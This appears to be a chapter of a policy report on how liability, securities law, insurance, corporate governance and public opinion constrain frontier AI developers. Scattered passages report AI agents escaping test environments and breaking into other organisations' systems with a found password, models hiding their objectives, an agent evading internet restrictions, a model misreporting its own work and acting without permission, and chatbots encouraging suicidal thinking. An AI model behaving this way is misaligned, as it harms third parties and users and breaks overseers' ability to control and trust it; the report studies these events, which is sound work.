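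That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but it meant no appeals court would review Conway's ruling, which other judges don't have to follow.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. About a month after the suit began, OpenAI introduced parental controls. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

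California's courts have since grouped many of the ChatGPT cases into one proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled in November, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

In these cases, both companies changed their products before any court found them liable. Publicity and pressure from officials probably contributed to these changes, along with the lawsuits. The families still face a difficult argument over causation, because a suicide usually has several causes and a jury must decide how much the chatbot contributed.

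### The Anthropic copyright settlement

The largest payment so far has come from a copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which requires no permission. But he also found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and that fair use did not cover keeping them in a permanent library.

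In a settlement that the court preliminarily approved in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic did not have to stop training on books, and it had already begun buying printed copies and scanning them. The case therefore changed how the company could acquire training data but did little to limit the models it could train.

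The writers who sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their work had far more bargaining power than most people with a complaint against an AI developer. They sued as a class, and American copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, so they did not have to prove what each pirated copy cost them. At the maximum, damages for 480,000 works would have come to $72 billion. A legislature that wanted more lawsuits over AI intrusions could set fixed damages for those too.

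### When a precaution pays

The prospect of a lawsuit can also make a company more careful. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million a year on better containment and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss to outsiders from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. If the developer always had to pay for the loss, spending the $5 million would save it $10 million a year on average.

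Now suppose that courts make it pay only 30% of the time. The saving falls to $3 million, so a developer that cared only about its own costs would skip the precaution, even though buying it would leave society $5 million better off. In general, the precaution pays for the developer when

*q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the developer has to pay, *p*₀ is the chance of a loss without the precaution, *p*₁ is the chance of a loss with it, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. With these numbers, *q* has to be above 50%.

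A developer can escape paying for harm in several ways before a case reaches trial. If victims notice the harm and trace it to the developer 80% of the time, sue in 75% of those cases and win half of the suits, the developer pays 30% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). Disclosure laws strengthen liability because people can sue only over harm they know about. For example, some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

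### Where liability fails

No court has said how well a developer must contain an autonomous agent during a test, or how quickly it must react to a warning. Developers' duties are also unclear for chatbots. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Unpredictable liability can make some companies too cautious and lead others to gamble that they will win in court.

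Many harms are also spread across so many people that no one has enough at stake to sue alone. If a $1 billion loss fell equally on 10 million people, each would lose $100, much less than the cost of a lawyer. A class action can combine their claims, but only if the cases are similar enough to try together.

A developer may also cause more harm than it can pay for. If the developer in the example could pay no more than $400 million, the precaution would save it only $4 million a year, even if courts always held it liable. Insurance can help with losses somewhat beyond a company's means, but a disaster that cost trillions of dollars would bankrupt any developer and leave its victims mostly uncompensated.

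Finally, courts are slow. The California lead paint case took 19 years to settle. A developer that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a $1 billion payment due in ten years at about $386 million today, which reduces the yearly saving in the example to $3.9 million. The developer would also have replaced the model many times during those ten years.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Supporters of strict liability want to extend it to frontier AI, and the SAFE AI bill would apply it to models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims would not have to prove what engineers at a company such as OpenAI should have done, which would help them because the field has few settled standards.

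In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell identified another advantage of strict liability. In negligence cases, courts ask how carefully a company acted but rarely whether it should have acted less often. A developer that has to pay for every accident, however careful it was, has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as to make each one safer.

One objection is that strict liability can give developers a weaker incentive to take precautions than negligence does when victims often fail to sue or to collect. Under strict liability, a developer that buys the $5 million precaution is still liable for the accidents that happen anyway. With a 30% chance of having to pay, it saves only $3 million. Under a negligence rule, the precaution could free it from liability, cutting its expected bill from $6 million (30% of $20 million) to nothing, which is more than the precaution costs. But this works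 only if the court knows that the precaution existed and was worth its cost, and in AI the developer is often the only one who knows.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to make up for disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer would pay extra after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Judges and juries would have to guess how much worse, and current law generally reserves punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct.

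Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful products and drive out small developers. That concern is serious when users share the blame, for example by ignoring a warning or deliberately misusing a model that anyone can download. It is much weaker when a company's own test harms a third party, as at Hugging Face, because the developer chose the model, the task and the safeguards, and the victim had no say in any of them.

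### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence in certain data-breach cases. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given a similar defence to AI developers certified by private organisations.

Supporters argue that companies would know in advance what the law requires and would have a reason to invite auditors. If certification required the $5 million precaution from the example, a developer might pay for it just to remove the threat of lawsuits.

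If a certificate protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have little financial reason to do more than the standard required, even if its engineers discovered a danger that the standard did not cover. The certificate may also be wrong. If PwC's favourable assessment of Facebook's privacy controls had given the company legal immunity, the users whose data Cambridge Analytica held would have had no claim against it. Evaluators disagree far more about how to test a frontier model than accountants do about how to test privacy controls, so a full safe harbour for AI developers would be premature.

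A weaker form of legal protection for certified developers is easier to defend. A court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let the plaintiff prove otherwise. The developer could lose that presumption if it had hidden relevant facts from its auditor. Plaintiffs would need discovery to find out whether a developer had done so, so a certificate should not end a case before discovery begins.

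## Investors, insurers and customers

A lawsuit over an AI accident can take years. Investors, insurers and business customers can act sooner because they do not have to prove that a developer did anything wrong. They can sell its shares, refuse to insure it or buy from a rival.

### The penalty for misleading investors

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks.

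Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought a company's new shares can sue if the registration statement was false or misleading about something important to investors. They do not have to show that the company lied or was careless. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can prove they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to question the company's engineers.

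Investors can recover roughly the fall below the offer price that the falsehood caused. If news of a concealed incident took Anthropic's shares 10% below that price, the claims could reach about $8 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps its penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million. But the securities claim only compensates investors for a fall in the share price, so a company that lies about a danger they would have ignored may owe them nothing.

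A separate fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers what a company tells the market after it lists. Investors who sue under this rule must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and executives who wilfully mislead investors can go to prison for up to 20 years. The rule also protects investors in private companies, but those companies do not have to publish a prospectus, so the public may never learn what they told investors.

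### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

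*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes more specific disclosures. Anthropic told investors about the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information and possible lawsuits over harm by autonomous agents. It also said it had delayed the main training run for its next model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. It had also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

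The prospectus also covered four models that had left their test environments and reached real systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Anthropic had published four cases by 9 September, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it had blamed the first three on a similar error in an outside partner's test environment. The prospectus therefore probably added details about those cases rather than revealing four new ones, although Almazora calls the failures previously undisclosed.

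The listing seems to have brought out more new information about the speed of Anthropic's research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for acceleration, a doubling of the usual pace, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

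Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The 2 November change may reflect a known legal risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for continuing to describe security failures as hypothetical after it had discovered one. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The 10 November change is harder to attribute to securities law alone, because METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's research five days earlier.

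Investors still had little basis for checking the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had kept its forecasts, among other material, out of METR's public assessment. When the threshold is met, the company's policy calls for measures such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, but it does not require the company to stop.

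A long list of warnings also protects the company, since investors who knew about a risk have a weaker legal case if it materialises. The 94 pages are evidence of legal caution as much as of candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic still played down the danger and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

### How the share price reacted

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, which implies an offer price of about $83. Investors could read about the escaped agents, the federal investigation and the threshold, and still paid more than Anthropic had expected.

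This does not prove that they ignored the risks, because the price might have been higher without those risks. The first-day rise was also ordinary. Since 1980, new US shares have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day of trading, according to the economist Jay Ritter's figures.

Some investors may have welcomed the news about the threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Faster research is good news to an investor who believes in that plan, although it calls for more precautions under Anthropic's own policy.

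On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, or that it meant the model was very powerful. One day's trading cannot show which explanation is right, but it is some evidence that caution does not always lower a developer's share price.

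### What insurers can require

An insurer turns a risk into a yearly price. If it estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay $300 million, it must charge at least $3 million a year, plus its costs and profit. A $300 million limit on cover is realistic for a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to that much cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was far lower.

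Suppose an audit convinced the insurer that the chance was only 0.5%. The developer would save about $1.5 million a year in premiums, but a six-person audit team would cost about $2.8 million at AVERI's planned spending per person. The discount would not pay for the audit, so the insurer would have to make the audit a condition of cover. Insurers in other industries have long done this. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured.

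A few specialists now do something similar for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses each customer's AI tool before insuring it. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it does not cover every mistake. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its insurance for AI agents to a standard that involves independent audits and repeated testing. These products mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI tools, and the cover is too small for a disaster caused by a frontier model.

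Many ordinary insurers would prefer not to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

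An exclusion puts pressure on a small company that cannot operate without insurance, but a large developer can pay claims itself. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay claims, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. A flaw in one model can affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas fires at different shops are mostly unrelated. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused 10,000 separate losses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

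Policy limits also leave insurers with no financial reason to care how far losses exceed the limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $100 billion one.

### What business customers ask for

Before a large company buys access to a model, it usually sends the developer a security questionnaire and asks for an independent report on how the developer protects customers' data. The contract sets how long the developer may keep that data, how soon it must report a breach and who pays if the model's output infringes a copyright. It typically caps the developer's liability, often at about a year's fees. These checks and terms would not normally reveal whether an agent could escape from one of the developer's own tests.

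Regulated customers can ask more of AI developers. According to Almazora, Anthropic recommends that investment advisers use a version of Claude with audit logs, which help them meet their record-keeping duties. Financial rules that were not written for AI therefore affect how an AI developer designs its product.

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that in a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and false answers as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% cited privacy and security. These are mostly risks to the buyer.

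Sales figures suggest the same priorities. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though the company disclosed its models' break-ins during the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers this slow for Anthropic and lists concerns about data retention, unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI as likely reasons. Revenue might have grown faster without the break-ins, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

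Switching suppliers is technically fairly easy, since many businesses reach models through an API and can redirect their requests. Even so, in a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, mostly to get better performance. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Customers can also push a developer towards fewer restrictions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to lift limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. An appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September, a month after another court had largely sided with the company.

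### What boards and trusts can do

A company's directors can stop a dangerous project without waiting for a customer to leave or an insurer to object. The usual worry is that directors answer to shareholders, who may want the project to continue.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so someone whose systems Claude broke into cannot. The status legally allows directors to put safety first, but it does little to make them do so.

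Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes five trustees with no financial stake in it. One recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. The trustees cannot veto a model by voting as shareholders, because their shares carry no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

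Anthropic's seven founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters including the election of the remaining directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that outside shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. This protects the company from investors who want more speed as well as those who want more caution, since both can sell their shares but can't easily outvote the founders.

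The trust's independence is limited. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the aim was to give experts in AI and ethics growing power over the board. But they also let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers, so *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questions whether the trust could do anything that shareholders opposed. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

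*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) offers a case for such an override, arguing that guardians who can overrule investors may harm both the investors and the mission. Its precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the West Bank. One dispute at an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that an owner can get around guardians who control only part of a business.

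Employees, too, can force a board to reverse a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone, so its power may be easier to use. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can also observe meetings of the company's board. But when the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how often the committee uses its power.

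Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who made no serious effort to monitor a company's main safety risks. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue such a claim, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it in 2021. The money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Directors who set up a monitoring system and then make poor decisions usually escape liability.

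### Harm to outsiders

A developer's shares fall when investors expect it to earn less. The developer may lose customers if its model leaks their data, but if the model breaks into a stranger's servers, the developer loses money mainly if the stranger can make it pay. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, which would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Investors in a company of that size could reasonably ignore such a bill.

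Securities law also focuses on harm to the company itself. Listed companies must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But the SEC defines an incident as a threat to the company's own systems or data, so an AI agent's attack on another organisation might not count.

Delay, by contrast, can be expensive. Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and let competitors pull ahead. If the company grows 45% a quarter, delaying all of that growth by six weeks would leave quarterly revenue about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion lower at its third-quarter size. The true cost should be smaller, because existing models would keep selling, but it could still be far more than the company would save by avoiding a few break-ins.

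Amodei's decision to delay anyway is evidence that a developer may slow down alone. But he also asked for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too, blocking models above certain capability levels unless safety and security kept pace.

Large investment funds may have a reason to care about the harm an AI developer does to others, because they own shares in thousands of companies that an AI accident could damage. A fund that gained $1 from a reckless developer and lost $2 on its other holdings would be better off if the developer slowed down. At Anthropic, though, the founders' votes leave such funds with little power beyond persuasion.

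Supporters of liability reply that the law can make investors and insurers care about outsiders' losses by making the developer pay for them. This depends on how often the developer has to pay, as the earlier example of a $5 million precaution showed. Compulsory insurance would help by ensuring that money was available for victims, and by charging the developer for the risk every year instead of only after an accident.

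The United States has used this approach for nuclear power since 1957. Each large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to worry about safety at one another's plants. Five frontier developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to match that total. Anthropic could afford that, but the requirement could keep a smaller company out of the market.

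Compulsory insurance has its own weaknesses. In 2022 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers often do much less to prevent accidents than supporters of this approach assume. Insurers would also have little accident data for setting a frontier model's premium, and the losses from an accident could far exceed what any insurance pool could pay. Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, so if courts decided that a developer owed nothing to strangers its AI agents had attacked, the policy would pay those victims nothing. A legislature would therefore have to settle who is liable before making insurance compulsory.

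## Public opinion and elections

Voters influence whether legislatures make developers liable for harm to third parties or restrain them in other ways. Most Americans want stricter control of AI, but only about a fifth count it among the most important issues facing the government.

### What people want

The polling centre AP-NORC questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two months after the summer 2026 incidents became public. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The view that it was developing too quickly was more common among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, so the Republican majority is barely distinguishable from an even split.

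*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow development.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

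Americans seem to be more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the joint highest share with Italy. The median was 34%, and South Korea was at 16%. In the same survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with a median of 55%. In Britain, a late 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. Both surveys predate the summer 2026 incidents, so attitudes may have hardened since.

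### How the wording changes the answer

Support for stopping AI development varies widely between polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed Americans in 2025. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, Common Dreams reports.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
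|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development, including stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Data for Progress | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |

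In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted to stop or slow down. Many people who would prefer to slow down will probably accept a pause if it is the only restraint offered, so support for a pause could be almost anywhere between 30% and 77%. The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But if a politician promised a full stop because of the 64% figure, half of those supporters might have wanted something milder.

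MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 33% of respondents picked a new federal agency when asked which three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were the top choice, at 48%, and 21% picked AI companies.

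Sponsors can also choose a question that suits them. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry association, found that 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted "a single national AI development policy". The industry was asking Congress at the time to override state AI laws, but a voter who wanted a very strict national law would have given the same answer.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, polled Americans in February 2025 for the news site Transformer. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% backed compulsory safety measures and approval by a government board before release. Only 7% preferred regulating users alone, with no rules for developers. Hardly anyone in the American debate proposes that system, so the 73% partly reflects how unattractive the alternative was.

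### How much people care

Navigator Research also asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44% and healthcare at 41%.

Over those ten months, support for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. So most people had already made up their minds about regulation, and what changed was how many thought it urgent. Urgency matters because a member of Congress can safely ignore a view held by two thirds of voters if those voters will all vote on other issues.

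People who do care have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### Campaign money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats and describes two rival networks.

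**Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district still got a nominee who favored regulation. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

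After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

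Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The defeats of industry-backed candidates are weak evidence that voters punished them for that backing. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including those supported by Public First. Democrats won both chambers, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes a wave in which many of these candidates would have lost anyway.

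The networks' wins are just as hard to interpret, because a group can raise its success rate by funding candidates who are already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed 86 winners in 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

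Earlier research also suggests modest effects. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party to choose between candidates. The networks' early focus on primaries was therefore sensible, though it did not prevent Bores's defeat.

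Money may still influence politicians even when it doesn't sway voters. A legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against them may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar. White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress rests largely on this fear and that their losses have weakened it. The same may now be true of Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left after the election. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

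### Votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the industry lost almost every local vote on 3 November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures but reports a similar result.

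Voters who opposed data centres were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. These concerns had little to do with escaping agents. In Texas, the new Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could restrict them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

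A developer that loses one site can look for another. In August 2025, after months of local protest over water and electricity use, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The company behind it pursued the project outside the city, so the protest did not stop it, but residents did win a redesigned cooling system that would use much less water. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow every developer but would not make any of them test models more carefully.

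### Protest, boycotts and staff pressure

Protests aimed at AI developers have been small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop trying to build more powerful AI. He ended the strike after about a month, and Anthropic continued that work.

Customers got a quicker response in early 2026. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on the day that Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and some users called for a boycott. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from one day to the next, while Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. OpenAI kept the contract, but within days it added language against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott had the unusual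 advantages of a simple grievance and a rival app that people could install in a minute.

Employees can have more influence over a company than customers do because they are harder to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

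### What developers did as concern rose

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

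A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) that the company's new monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes.

Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so it deserves more weight than a statement of concern. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since businesses can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work, and it faced legal pressure from California and the Federal Trade Commission. Public opinion could have contributed, but the commercial and legal reasons could each explain the cancellation without it.

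In September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By the start of December, Amodei was also asking for legal limits on frontier models.

A sceptic can explain these calls by self-interest. A limit on everyone means a careful company doesn't have to slow down alone, and it may keep the leading company ahead. Asking for one also carries little risk while Trump opposes federal legislation. OpenAI's position looks particularly awkward, because its chief executive called for a slower pace while its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a network that fights strict rules. Brockman's donations are personal, but voters could fairly ask which of the two speaks for the company.

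The executives can be sincere despite their self-interest. Amodei delayed Anthropic's own training without waiting for a law, although investors did not punish the company for the delay.

The timing suggests that majority opinion alone did not make developers slow down. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll from early 2026 in which six in ten registered voters already thought the use of AI was moving too fast, but developers did not slow down then. They slowed down after the incidents, when investigations and lawsuits were arriving and the share of people who called AI a priority was rising. These pressures came too close together to separate their effects. The incidents and the legal exposure probably mattered most, with public concern making both harder to wait out.

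### Why opinion is a blunt instrument

People can react only to what they hear about. Anthropic's earliest break-ins could not affect public opinion for months because nobody knew about them, while the attack on Hugging Face became news because the victim reported it. A company that finds and publishes its own failures may therefore attract more anger than one that never looks for them.

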